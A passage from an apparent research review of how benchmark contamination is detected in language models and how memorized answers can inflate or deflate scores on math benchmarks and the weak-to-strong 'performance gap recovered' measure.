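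CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets almost perfectly in models with known training data. This was easier because the seen datasets were mostly broad sources such as Wikipedia and GitHub, while many of the unseen ones were benchmarks. In more convincing experiments, Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned four models on each of ten datasets, and the CoDeC score rose above 90% every time. The score also rose when they fine-tuned on reworded benchmarks, which an n-gram search would miss.

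This sensitivity also means that CoDeC cannot show which problems a model has seen. After training on part of MMLU, a model also scored high on MMLU questions that the researchers had held back. A high score may therefore mean that the model saw the test, or only that it saw a lot of similar material. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning and scores below 60% as generally no evidence of contamination. They also recommend comparing models, since an unusually diverse dataset can score up to 60% without any exposure.

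### Two audits that disagree about Llama

In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) applied CoDeC to four recent models before using MATH and GSM8K to test a training method. They used Pythia-1.4B as a clean reference because its training data predates both benchmarks.

| Model | CoDeC score on MATH (%) | CoDeC score on GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 14.8 | 1.3 |
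| Gemma-2-2B | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9 | 28.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 51.2 | 34.9 |
| Falcon3-3B-Instruct | 70.8 | 78.1 |

Senatorov and colleagues concluded that all four recent models had trained on parts of both benchmarks. Llama was slightly more contaminated than Qwen by their numbers, whereas Wu and colleagues found heavy contamination in Qwen and hardly any in Llama.

The tests disagree mostly because they measure different things. A model completes a problem only if it gets every missing token right, but a problem counts toward the CoDeC score if the model becomes even slightly less confident. A model that had read thousands of similar competition problems could easily fail the completion test and still have a raised CoDeC score. Llama's CoDeC score of 51.2% is not the share of MATH it has memorized. By the thresholds of Zawalski and colleagues, that score would not count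 as evidence of contamination on its own, so the case for contamination depends on the comparison with Pythia.

The results also depend on which problems are tested. Senatorov and colleagues used 9,951 MATH problems. The official test set has only 5,000, so at least 4,951 of theirs came from the official training set, which developers are free to train on. Zawalski and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 99% on GSM8K's training problems and 24% on its test problems. Qwen's developers had deliberately trained on the training problems and filtered out questions that overlapped heavily with the test problems. The two audits also tested different Llama models, a base model with 8 billion parameters and a chat model with 3 billion.

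Pythia is an imperfect reference. The MATH dataset came out after Pythia's training data was fixed, but many of its problems had been on the web for years, so Pythia may have seen some of them. That would make the gap between Pythia and the newer models too small. But Pythia is also smaller and weaker than the newer models and probably has more to learn from an added example, which would make the gap too large. Zawalski and colleagues advise using a reference model of similar size and architecture.

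Senatorov and colleagues also made a version of GSM8K in which the symbols for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division have new meanings, and every model's score fell to 0%. They argue that only memorization of the original text can explain the difference. I don't think this follows, because they added the new definitions to each prompt. If the scored text includes those definitions, seeing one set would make the next much easier to predict. Zawalski and colleagues found that repeated material of this kind can push the score to zero even for text the model trained on.

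When the model and problems are closer to those in Wu and colleagues' audit, CoDeC's results largely match the audit's. On the problem statements of MATH-500, Zawalski and colleagues report scores of 70% for Qwen2.5-7B, 27% for Llama-3.1-8B and 4% for Pythia-1.4B. On the solutions, Llama scores higher than Qwen, at 37% to 14%, though neither score is high.

Individual scores can still be badly wrong. Llama-3.1-8B scored 62% on AIME 2025, which it cannot have seen, and only 41% on AIME 2024. With 30 problems, chance alone can move a score by 10 points or more, and Zawalski and colleagues suggest using at least 100 problems. The test can also miss problems a model has seen. The chat version of Qwen3-14B scored only 14% on the MATH-500 problem statements, even though its base model can complete over two-fifths of them when given 60% of the text.

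I think Qwen's exposure to MATH-500 is well established, because two quite different tests gave the same result. Llama has probably trained on a lot of material like MATH, and perhaps on some of the test problems, but the evidence that it memorized many of them is weak. Llama's failure to recite the benchmark is not enough to show that it is an uncontaminated control.

### Comparing scores across benchmarks

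*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) measures the effect of exposure, whereas the methods above look for exposure itself. It tests whether a model does better on a benchmark than its score on a similar one would predict. The method needs only scores, so it also works on models that outsiders can use but not inspect.

The two benchmarks may differ in difficulty, so the researchers first ran about 20 reference models on both and fitted a curve from one set of scores to the other. For a target model *M*, the estimated inflation is

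$$\delta = S_D(M) - H\big(S_{\text{ref}}(M)\big)$$

where *S*<sub>D</sub> is its score on the suspect benchmark, *S*<sub>ref</sub> is its score on the comparison benchmark, and *H* is the fitted curve. In their example, a model scores 60% on the comparison benchmark, which corresponds to 37% on the suspect one. It actually scores 72%, so δ is 35 points. Resampling the problems and the reference models shows whether chance could produce a gap that large.

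The comparison benchmark determines what kind of inflation the method can find. Reworded problems reveal gains that depend on the exact wording, while newly generated problems of the same type also reveal gains that survive rewording. Dekoninck and colleagues tested this by training models on half of a benchmark. New problems exposed 98% of the contaminated models, and the estimated inflation closely tracked the true gap in scores between the two halves. On GSM8K, among the models that reworded problems exposed, the estimated inflation was on average 2.3 times as large with new problems as with reworded ones.

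None of the existing models used as references did unexpectedly badly on reworded problems. Tests with new problems found five cases of inflated scores, including about 8 points for Mistral-7B on GSM8K. A poorly chosen comparison test can make inflation look much larger. Microsoft's Phi-2 appeared to be inflated by 39 points on GSM8K when the comparison was MathQA, a multiple-choice test. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect the format was responsible, since Phi-2 could write out its reasoning on GSM8K but had to answer MathQA with a single token.

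The biggest limitation for oversight research is that δ is relative to the reference models. If they have all gained 10 points from seeing MATH, a target model that gained the same 10 points will look clean. ConStat can also miss contamination that raises scores on both benchmarks, and it doesn't show why a model did unusually well. Developers can produce the same pattern without training on any test problems if they choose among many versions of a model by benchmark score.

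### Probing internal activations

Seeing a problem in training might leave a trace in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading a text, even when its output looks normal. Researchers can test for this trace with a simple classifier called a linear probe. They give the probe activations from the suspect benchmark and from problems the model hasn't seen, and check whether it can tell them apart.

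A probe trained to separate seen from unseen problems will use any difference between the two sets. If the unseen problems are newer, it can pick up on topic or style. Braun points to earlier work in which a classifier with no access to the model separated seen from unseen texts on several standard tests of this kind. A fair test needs unseen problems that nobody could distinguish from the benchmark by reading them. GSM1k, a newly written imitation of GSM8K, comes close, but most benchmarks have no such counterpart. The probe must also read the activations before the answer appears, or it may detect that the problem is easy for the model.

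Probes for a model's internal sense of familiarity have performed poorly so far. An earlier probe scored 54.0 and 51.9, where guessing scores 50, on models that researchers had deliberately trained on one or two copies of a benchmark. Braun built a version with much stricter controls, and it also found no contamination in deliberately contaminated models. One result looked significant at first (p = 0.0075), but the p-value rose to 0.0745 after Braun accounted for uncertainty in the correction for differences between the texts. Models may still have an internal sense of familiarity that these probes couldn't reliably find. For now, a negative result from a probe is not a good reason to trust a benchmark.

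### Evidence of exposure and evidence of effect

A model may have memorized a problem that it could have solved anyway, so the memory adds nothing to its score. It may also have stored a solution that it doesn't use when answering. The only direct way to measure the effect of exposure on the score is to compare the same model with and without it, as Singh's crossover design in *LeakScale* does. Outside researchers can't do that for the pretraining of Qwen or Llama.

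A model can give a benchmark's original answers to altered problems without having memorized them. Senatorov and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write out its calculation as a graph and then state an answer. They tested it on a version of GSM8K that gave symbols new meanings but kept the numbers the same. When they ran the graphs under the new meanings, 44.3% gave the right result. Only 0.2% of the stated answers were right, but 42.0% matched the original GSM8K answers. They took this as a sign that the model was repeating memorized answers, but a model that ignored the new meanings and did ordinary arithmetic would also give the original answers.

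Wu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, some of which it had clearly seen, and on AIME 2025, which it could not have seen. Given the full problems and using the most probable token at each step, it solved four problems from 2024 and five from 2025. Its average score over 16 sampled attempts per problem, a more stable measure, was 18.3% on 2024 and 6.9% on 2025. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct also fell, from 5.4% to 0.4%, even though its base model had not completed any AIME 2024 problem from 60% of the text. The 2025 exam may have been harder for these models, so Qwen's 11-point drop does not measure how much it gained from having seen some of the 2024 exam.

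## Results on new and altered problems

The easiest way to estimate the effect of exposure on a score is to test the same model on problems it cannot have seen. If the new problems are as hard as the old ones, the drop in score estimates the inflation. Researchers have obtained new problems by commissioning imitations of old benchmarks, changing the numbers in old problems, and waiting for the next competition. In each case, the new problems may not be equally hard.

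### What a drop in score measures

Suppose a model has memorized a share *f* of a benchmark's problems. Its score is a weighted average:

$$\text{observed accuracy} = f \times a_{\text{memorized}} + (1-f) \times a_{\text{unseen}}$$

Here *a* is the model's accuracy on each group of problems. If *f* is 0.3 and the model solves 90% of the memorized problems and 60% of the others, it scores 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 60 = 69%. On a fresh set of the same difficulty it would score 60%, so the inflation is 9 points. In general,

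$$\text{inflation} = f \times (a_{\text{memorized}} - a_{\text{unseen}})$$

The drop alone does not determine *f*, the fraction of the benchmark that the model memorized. A 9-point drop would also fit a model that had memorized 90% of the benchmark and gained only 10 points on those problems. But accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a model that scores 60% on unseen problems can gain at most 40 points on memorized ones. To gain 9 points overall, it must have memorized at least 9/40 of the benchmark, or 22.5%.

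Recalling memorized answers can add little to a strong model's score on an easy benchmark. A model that solves 95% of unseen problems can gain at most 5 percentage points, even if it has memorized every answer. A small drop in its score on new problems is therefore weak evidence that the test was not in its training data.

The formula also assumes that the memorized problems are no easier than the rest. If easy problems circulate more, the model would have solved many of them anyway, and the difference between the two accuracies overstates the gain from memorization. A fresh set with the same mix of easy and hard problems as the original avoids this error.

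### GSM1k

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) made the best-known comparison of this kind in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their company, Scale AI, paid human annotators about $180,000 to write and check GSM1k, a 1,205-problem imitation of GSM8K.

Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to invent new ones that took a given number of steps. Other annotators then solved the new problems without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers threw out any problem on which the two answers differed. They also matched GSM8K's answer sizes, because large numbers are harder for models. They kept 1,205 of the 2,108 draft problems.

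GSM1k seems to match GSM8K well for people. Annotators asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new set may be slightly easier. Zhang and colleagues also tested two models whose training data predates GSM8K and found little difference between their scores on the two sets. That check is weaker because the largest version of GPT-2 solved under 1% of either set, so its score could hardly have dropped.

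The table shows accuracy in percent and the drop in percentage points. The main prompt included five worked examples from GSM8K's training set, while the alternative prompt used examples from elsewhere.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop | Drop with alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd (Mistral 7B) | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
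| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.2 | 54.4 | 0.8 | −1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

Accuracy dropped on new problems for the Phi and Mistral families at almost every size, and to a lesser extent for Yi, Gemma, CodeLlama and the Xwin math models. It hardly dropped for the frontier models of 2024. Even models with large drops could solve many new problems, and Phi-2 still solved half of GSM1k. By the formula above, Yi-6B-Chat would need to have memorized only 12% of GSM8K to gain 8 points, while Math-Shepherd would need 29% to gain 7.2, because it could already solve more of the problems without memorizing them.

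Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why frontier models' scores did not drop. The developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may be good enough at arithmetic that memorized answers add nothing. They lean toward the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

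They also checked whether the drops were linked to signs of memorization. They measured how much probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test problems, and models that assigned it more probability tended to drop more. The paper's abstract reports this relationship as a Spearman r² of 0.36, but its analysis section gives 0.36 as the correlation itself. An r² of 0.36 would mean that the models' ranking on one measure accounts for 36% of the variation in their ranking on the other, while a correlation of 0.36 would account for only 13%. The paper also reports a Kendall correlation of 0.29. Kendall correlations are usually about two-thirds of the Spearman value, so this fits the weaker relationship better.

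Several models do not fit the pattern. Of all the models, Mixtral-8x22B assigned the GSM8K text the lowest probability and its chat version assigned it the highest, yet both models' scores dropped by 2 to 3 points. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, although it assigned the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its reward model, which was trained on synthetic data, passed on information about GSM8K solutions.

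### Explanations other than recall

Braun objects that memorization is only one possible explanation for the GSM1k gap. The new problems could be harder in some way that nobody controlled for, or the models could have adapted to GSM8K's style. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, likewise concludes that the results do not separate contamination from other causes.

Greater difficulty alone does not convincingly explain the lower scores on the new problems. Harder problems should lower the scores of similarly able models by similar amounts, but Phi-2 dropped by 6.3 points and Llama 2 70B by 0.8, although both solved a little over half of GSM8K. The human solving rates are also evidence against this explanation.

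Adaptation to GSM8K's style is harder to rule out. Training a model on thousands of imitation GSM8K problems may improve its score on GSM8K more than on GSM1k, even if the training data includes no test problems. The results with the alternative prompt are consistent with some such effect. When the worked examples did not come from GSM8K, Llama 3 8B Instruct's drop shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3.

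GSM1k may also no longer be unseen. Zhang and colleagues had to send the problems to other companies' servers to test closed models, and in 2024 they committed to publishing the whole set by June 2025.

### Old problems with new numbers

Changing an existing problem takes less work than writing a new one. GSM-Symbolic has 100 templates based on GSM8K, each of which can produce many versions with different names and quantities. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) uses GSM-Symbolic for this reason, and notes that models frequently do worse on it than on the original problems. A functional version of MATH covers 41.2% of that benchmark with programs that generate new numbers. Zhang and colleagues cite its 2024 results as a sign of substantial contamination, even in the frontier models of the time. Putnam-AXIOM makes variants of problems from the Putnam, an American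 university competition.

People wrote the templates for these benchmarks by hand. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write templates instead. For each problem, the model writes a template with blanks, a program that picks suitable values for the blanks, and a second program that computes the answer. The second program must produce the known answer when given the original values. Experts solved all 220 resulting competition problems and found no errors.

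Cheng and colleagues tested 16 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on original and altered versions of four benchmarks. One of the benchmarks, Beyond-AIME, is at least as hard as the hardest AIME problems but much less widely used.

| Benchmark | Original problems | Average score on originals (%) | Average score on altered versions (%) | Change | Models that dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
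| GSM8K | 1,319 | 94.85 | 95.20 | +0.35 | 1 of 16 |
| Beyond-AIME | 100 | 58.34 | 57.30 | −1.04 | 10 of 16 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 79.21 | 72.13 | −7.08 | 16 of 16 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 84.46 | 70.25 | −14.21 | 16 of 16 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models were familiar with specific AIME problems. Altering Beyond-AIME in the same way barely changed scores, so altering hard problems does not always make them harder. Scores dropped twice as much on the 2024 exam as on the 2025 exam, and the 2024 exam had been public for a year longer. The GSM8K result is less informative, because a model that solves 95% of the altered versions could gain at most 5 points from memorizing the originals.

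If recall explained the whole drop on AIME 2024, a model with these average scores would need to have memorized at least 48% of the exam (14.21 / 29.75). That is possible for a famous exam with short answers, but high enough that other causes are worth considering.

The small number of problems is also a concern. Each AIME set has only 30, so a 14-point drop is about four problems. If four or five problems happened to become much harder when their numbers changed, all 16 models' scores would drop together. The confidence interval of 11.4 to 17.0 points doesn't cover this risk, because it measures variation between models, not between problems. Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other models writing the templates, and scores on AIME 2024 again dropped about twice as much as on AIME 2025. The result is therefore unlikely to be a fluke of one set of templates, though all three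 sets start from the same 30 problems.

### Why scores fall on altered problems

The problem about 2²⁴ and perfect *n*th powers can show how recall, a misapplied method and ordinary difficulty lead to different mistakes. Suppose a researcher replaces 2²⁴ with 4³⁶. Since 4³⁶ equals 2⁷², the correct answer is the number of divisors of 72 greater than 1, which is 11. A model that repeats the memorized answer will give 7. A model that counts the divisors greater than 1 of the written exponent, 36, will get 8. A model that uses the correct method but misses one divisor of 72 will get 10.

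Only the answer 7 suggests recall of the original answer. The answer 8 comes from a memorized method that no longer fits, and a model could have learned that method from a textbook without seeing the benchmark. Cheng and colleagues found similar mistakes on the altered AIME problems. In one case a model treated a grid as square, as it was in the original, and in another it stopped after four cases when the new numbers required more. MATH-Perturb targets this weakness with 279 pairs based on MATH's hardest problems, with changes that require a different solution method.

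Accuracy can also fall on an altered problem because the problem is harder. Cheng and colleagues made another group of variants that change the calculation and had a model select the hardest ones. On 14 AIME problems from 2024, average accuracy was 84.9% on the originals, 68.7% on the changed versions and 58.6% on the variants selected as hardest. The changed versions and the hardest variants were equally new to the models, so the 10-point gap between them comes from difficulty. On AMO-Bench, a collection of olympiad problems that the models mostly failed, the same process made the problems easier, and accuracy rose from 31.8% to 44.6%.

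The drop in a model's score on altered problems can be larger than the amount by which memorization inflated its original score, because the altered problems may be harder or the model may misapply a method. The drop can also be smaller, because a model that has seen a worked solution may also do better on a version with new numbers.

Individual models also differed widely from the averages. MiniMax M2 lost 29 points on AIME 2024, twice the average, and GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth place to twelfth. An experimenter who used original AIME scores to decide which of two models was stronger could pick the wrong one.

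### Whether rewriting restores clean scores

In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether 20 ways of rewriting benchmarks could undo the effects of exposure, which would let researchers keep using old benchmarks. They chose 10 models with 3 to 34 billion parameters that had passed three contamination tests, then deliberately trained them on five benchmarks, including GSM8K.

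They judged each rewriting method by two measures. Fidelity is the share of questions on which the clean model gets the same result in the original and rewritten versions. Resistance is the share of rewritten questions on which the model gets the same result before and after contamination. Comparing question by question is stricter than comparing total scores, because a model that solves questions 1 and 2 of the original and questions 4 and 5 of the rewritten version has the same total on both, even though the two versions test different things.

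No rewriting method had higher resistance than the unchanged questions on every one of the five benchmarks. On GSM8K, with the benchmark mixed into other training data, resistance was 0.748 without rewriting and 0.747 after translating the questions into Chinese and back. A combination of added context, new sentence structure and synonyms raised it to 0.768, but fidelity was only 0.811, meaning that a clean model's answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse on almost a fifth of the questions.

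This is discouraging for anyone who plans to reword GSM8K, but low resistance isn't necessarily due to recall. Training on GSM8K solutions can also teach a model arithmetic and the expected format, which would change its results on any version of the test. Translation into Chinese raised resistance from 0.709 to 0.966 on RepliQA, a set of questions about invented facts, but made no difference on GSM8K. Whatever the models learned from GSM8K carried over into Chinese, which could mean that they recognized the problems or had become better at solving them.

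Methods that created new questions from the old ones had much higher resistance, up to 0.98, but their fidelity was between 0.66 and 0.77. Sun, Wang and colleagues tested these methods only on science and general-knowledge questions, so their results do not show how well changing the numbers in math problems works.

### Competitions before and after training

Each year's competitions provide new problems, with no need to rewrite old ones. Difficulty varies from year to year, so Qwen's lower score on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024 was hard to interpret. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models soon after each competition, corrected for this with human results. If a score of 10 in one year and 9 in the next put students at the same rank, a model's scores should differ by a similar amount.

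Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than expected from their 2025 results, after human scores were used to correct for difficulty. QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher than expected. The discrepancy was much smaller on the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), which is less famous. The correction assumes that a change in difficulty affects models and students equally. That assumption may be wrong for any one exam, but it is hard to see why this would produce a large gap on the AIME and a much smaller one on HMMT.

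A new exam may still contain problems that were already online in similar form. The same project found eight such problems in AIME 2025 and one in HMMT 2025. Most were easy, and leaving them in did not affect the overall results.

Researchers' own experimental data can also overlap with past exams. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) started with 135 AIME problems from 2022 to 2026 and found that 53 overlapped with DAPO, a set of training problems for reinforcement learning. Removing these and two more that overlapped with the validation data left only 2 of the 30 problems from 2022 and 4 of the 30 from 2023, but all 60 from 2024 and 2025.

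Small models can improve on exams held after their release. In *Seirênes* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AIME 2026 from 5.3% to 17.8%. The exam took place in February 2026, long after the model's release, so recall from pretraining is not a plausible explanation. *Seirênes* also argues that the model had not reliably memorized AIME 2024, because it scored only 10.2% on that exam before the training. This argument is less convincing, since Kocyigit and Yildirim found that the advantage from contamination can disappear from a model's scores and return after further training.

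School competitions have become too easy to be useful for testing the strongest models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes how MathArena retired its competition tests and replaced them with questions based on recent research papers. MathArena publishes a new set each month, drops each set after three months, and runs the models without internet access. The table gives accuracy in percent on the three latest sets of final-answer questions.

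| Model | August 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.5 | 91.5 | 90.4 |
| Opus 5.5 | 86.0 | 82.1 | 79.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.5 | 87.7 | 83.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.9 | 64.2 | 45.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 43.9 | 45.3 | 38.3 |

Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues report that models almost always score about the same on question sets from before and after the models' release, which suggests that contamination has had little effect on these questions. Kimi's 19-point drop in October is near the edge of what chance can explain, since each set has only about 50 questions. These results cover questions that have been public for a few months, so they don't extend to a benchmark like MATH, which has had years to spread.

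Models now also do well on new problems that require full proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron system officially entered the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 30 out of 42, one point above the cutoff for a gold medal. The competition's graders marked the proofs. The best of six models that MathArena tested on the 2025 olympiad scored 16.

### Problems that nobody had solved

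An open problem has no published answer for a model to recall. In MathArena's August 2026 set, 25 of the 57 research questions came from papers that had just resolved an open problem. AI systems have since solved open problems themselves.

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reports that the manuscripts contain solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, and that OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026). That is a success rate of about 9%, counting partial progress.

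In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Some of OpenAI's 372 problems might have had solutions in overlooked papers, but nobody had published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so recall of a published answer cannot explain Claude's result. Claude surely drew on techniques and partial results from its training data, but mathematicians also draw on what they have read, and this is skill by any reasonable definition.

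These achievements are still very weak evidence about an oversight experiment that uses a small open model and an old benchmark. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved about 5% of AIME 2026 before further training, so an unreleased frontier model's abilities don't show what this smaller model can do. The related Qwen2.5-Math-7B could also complete over half of MATH-500 from partial prompts, and it has those problems memorized regardless of what a different model proves in 2026.

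The inflation formula shows why such experiments are especially vulnerable to memorization. Recall can barely raise the score of a frontier model that solves nearly every unseen problem on a benchmark. But suppose a small model has memorized half of the benchmark and solves 80% of the memorized problems and 40% of the others. It scores 60%, of which 20 points are inflation.

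## How memorized answers shift the measured weak-to-strong gain

Memorized answers can make a weak-to-strong result look better or worse than it is. Performance gap recovered (PGR) combines three scores, and recall can raise any of them. If recall mostly raises the strong model's score after training on the weak supervisor's labels, PGR goes up. If it mostly raises the strong ceiling or the weak supervisor's score, PGR goes down.

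### Leakage in the original experiments

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They turned 22 public language benchmarks, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, into yes/no questions. They also had the models find the best first move in chess puzzles from lichess.org. For the last task, predicting which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred, they used OpenAI's private ChatGPT data.

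With plain training on weak labels, PGR on the language benchmarks was above 0.2 even for very weak supervisors and often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess it was near zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were closer in size. On chatbot replies it was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. EleutherAI later ran the language experiments on two open models, Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B, and found consistent weak-to-strong generalization across 21 datasets.

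PGR was highest on public benchmarks and lowest on private data, as one would expect if memorized labels raised it. But the tasks differ in many other ways, and the chess puzzles were public too. Burns and colleagues list the gap between the language and chatbot results as an open question.

Burns and colleagues warned about a broader kind of pretraining leakage than memorized answers. The models learned from text in which people perform these tasks at a human level. Burns and colleagues thought it highly likely, for instance, that GPT-4's pretraining data contained simple science questions similar to those in SciQ, one of their benchmarks. Human-level ability may therefore be unusually easy to draw out of these models, whereas a superhuman model would have no such examples of superhuman performance. A narrower worry is that the data contained the SciQ questions themselves, with their answers.

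*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) similarly distinguishes "task contamination", where the pretraining data includes a benchmark's training examples, from the more severe case where it includes the test examples. A model that has seen 10,000 questions in the style of GSM8K may solve a new one by completing a familiar pattern. Fresh test problems keep the model from recalling memorized answers, but it can still rely on familiar patterns because a new competition problem resembles thousands of old ones.

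One result on the chatbot task suggests that the broad kind of leakage matters. Before the weak training, Burns and colleagues trained the strong model to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without showing it which replies people preferred. This raised PGR by about 0.1 to 0.2, even though they gave the strong ceiling the same extra training. They noted that some replies came from humans or stronger models, which may have caused leakage similar to that in pretraining. The text contained no preference labels for the model to memorize, so familiarity with the material was enough to make weak supervision work better.

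Burns and colleagues also conjectured that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because prompting works especially well on text that the model already finds probable, but they did not test this. When they put five correctly labeled examples in the prompt, the largest models did about as well as fine-tuned ones on many of the seven tasks they used.

### A student that had never seen a label

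Burns and colleagues ran an experiment on images to test whether weak-to-strong generalization can occur without leakage. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, and the students were two versions of DINO, a vision model trained on unlabeled images. AlexNet labeled 40,000 images from the ImageNet benchmark. The researchers kept DINO's weights fixed and trained a linear classifier on its activations, then tested it on another 10,000 images. The table gives accuracy in percent.

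| Student | AlexNet alone | Student with AlexNet's labels | Student with correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 0.58 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 0.42 |

Neither student could have recalled an answer, because DINO's pretraining included no classification labels. Both still clearly beat their supervisor. Weak-to-strong generalization can therefore happen without recall, and the gains here are similar in size to those on language tasks.

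The experiment cannot show how much recall contributed to the language results. It is also only loosely comparable to mathematics. Recognizing an object takes no chain of reasoning, and the students had to learn the categories from AlexNet's labels, whereas a language model can already interpret a math problem. A linear classifier on fixed activations may also be less able to copy its supervisor's mistakes than a fully fine-tuned model. This difference may not matter much, since Burns and colleagues found similar patterns on language tasks with both methods.

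ViT-B/8 gained more accuracy than ResNet-50 (7.6 points versus 4.1) but had a lower PGR because its ceiling was much higher. The ceiling also determines how strongly memorized test items affect PGR.

### PGR as a weighted average

Suppose the strong model has memorized a share *f* of the test items. Let *w* be the weak supervisor's score, which for now is the same on memorized and unseen items. Let *s* be the strong model's score after weak training and *c* its ceiling, with the subscripts *M* for memorized items and *U* for unseen ones. The measured PGR is then

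$$\text{PGR}_{\text{obs}} = \frac{f(s_M - w) + (1-f)(s_U - w)}{f(c_M - w) + (1-f)(c_U - w)}$$

Each group also has a PGR of its own, so *s*<sub>M</sub> − *w* equals PGR<sub>M</sub> × (*c*<sub>M</sub> − *w*), and the same holds for the unseen items. Substituting these gives a weighted average:

$$\text{PGR}_{\text{obs}} = q\,\text{PGR}_M + (1-q)\,\text{PGR}_U, \qquad q = \frac{f(c_M - w)}{f(c_M - w) + (1-f)(c_U - w)}$$

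The weight *q* depends on the share of memorized items and on the gap between ceiling and supervisor on those items. Memorized items usually have a high ceiling, so *q* is usually larger than their share.

All the numbers in the following examples are illustrative. Say the supervisor scores 0.40 on everything. On unseen items the strong model scores 0.45 after weak training and has a ceiling of 0.60, so PGR is 0.05/0.20 = 0.25. On memorized items it scores 0.90 with a ceiling of 0.95, so PGR is 0.50/0.55 = 0.91. If the model has memorized 30% of the items, then

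$$q = \frac{0.3 \times 0.55}{0.3 \times 0.55 + 0.7 \times 0.20} = \frac{0.165}{0.305} = 0.54$$

and the measured PGR is 0.54 × 0.91 + 0.46 × 0.25 = 0.61. Fewer than a third of the items carry more than half of the weight. A reader would conclude that weak supervision closed most of the gap, when on problems the model had not seen it closed a quarter.

### When weak labels suppress recall

Weak training can also make a model worse at reproducing memorized answers. Suppose it scores only 0.50 on the memorized items after weak training, while a copy trained on correct labels still reaches 0.95. PGR on those items is then 0.10/0.55 = 0.18, and the measured PGR falls to 0.21. This is slightly below the method's 0.25 on unseen items, so memorization now makes the method look worse.

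There are good reasons to think fine-tuning can keep a strong model from using answers it has memorized. Burns and colleagues found that strong models learn some of their supervisors' mistakes, and that when the strong model was much larger than its supervisor, this could start to lower accuracy before the end of the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment, which they could identify only by checking the correct answers, raised performance gap recovered (PGR) by 0.15. In an extreme test, they added the supervisor's opinion to every question so that the strong model could copy it, and average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. Any memorized answers were still in the model's weights, but they didn't help when copying was so easy. Schaeffer and colleagues found that fine-tuning, even on correct solutions to other MATH problems, weakened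 the memorized solutions of heavily contaminated models.

The two effects can also cancel, so an average that looks right does not show that memorization had no effect. With the numbers above, the measured PGR would be exactly 0.25 if the model scored about 0.54 on memorized items, perhaps because it recalled some answers and lost others. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) makes a similar point about methods that try to undo contamination. If a method leaves half of the questions inflated and pushes the other half equally far below a clean model's level, the average gap is zero even though the method has restored none of the questions.

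These opposite biases can make the worse of two methods look far better. The method in the first example has a PGR of only 0.25 on unseen items, but it preserves recall, so its measured PGR is 0.61. Suppose a second method draws out twice as much skill, raising the score on unseen items to 0.50 (a PGR of 0.5), but suppresses recall so that memorized items also score 0.50. Its measured PGR is 0.33.

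The confidence term that Burns and colleagues added to the training objective might also change how much recall survives. The full objective is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f(x), f_w(x)) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f(x), \hat{f}(x))$$

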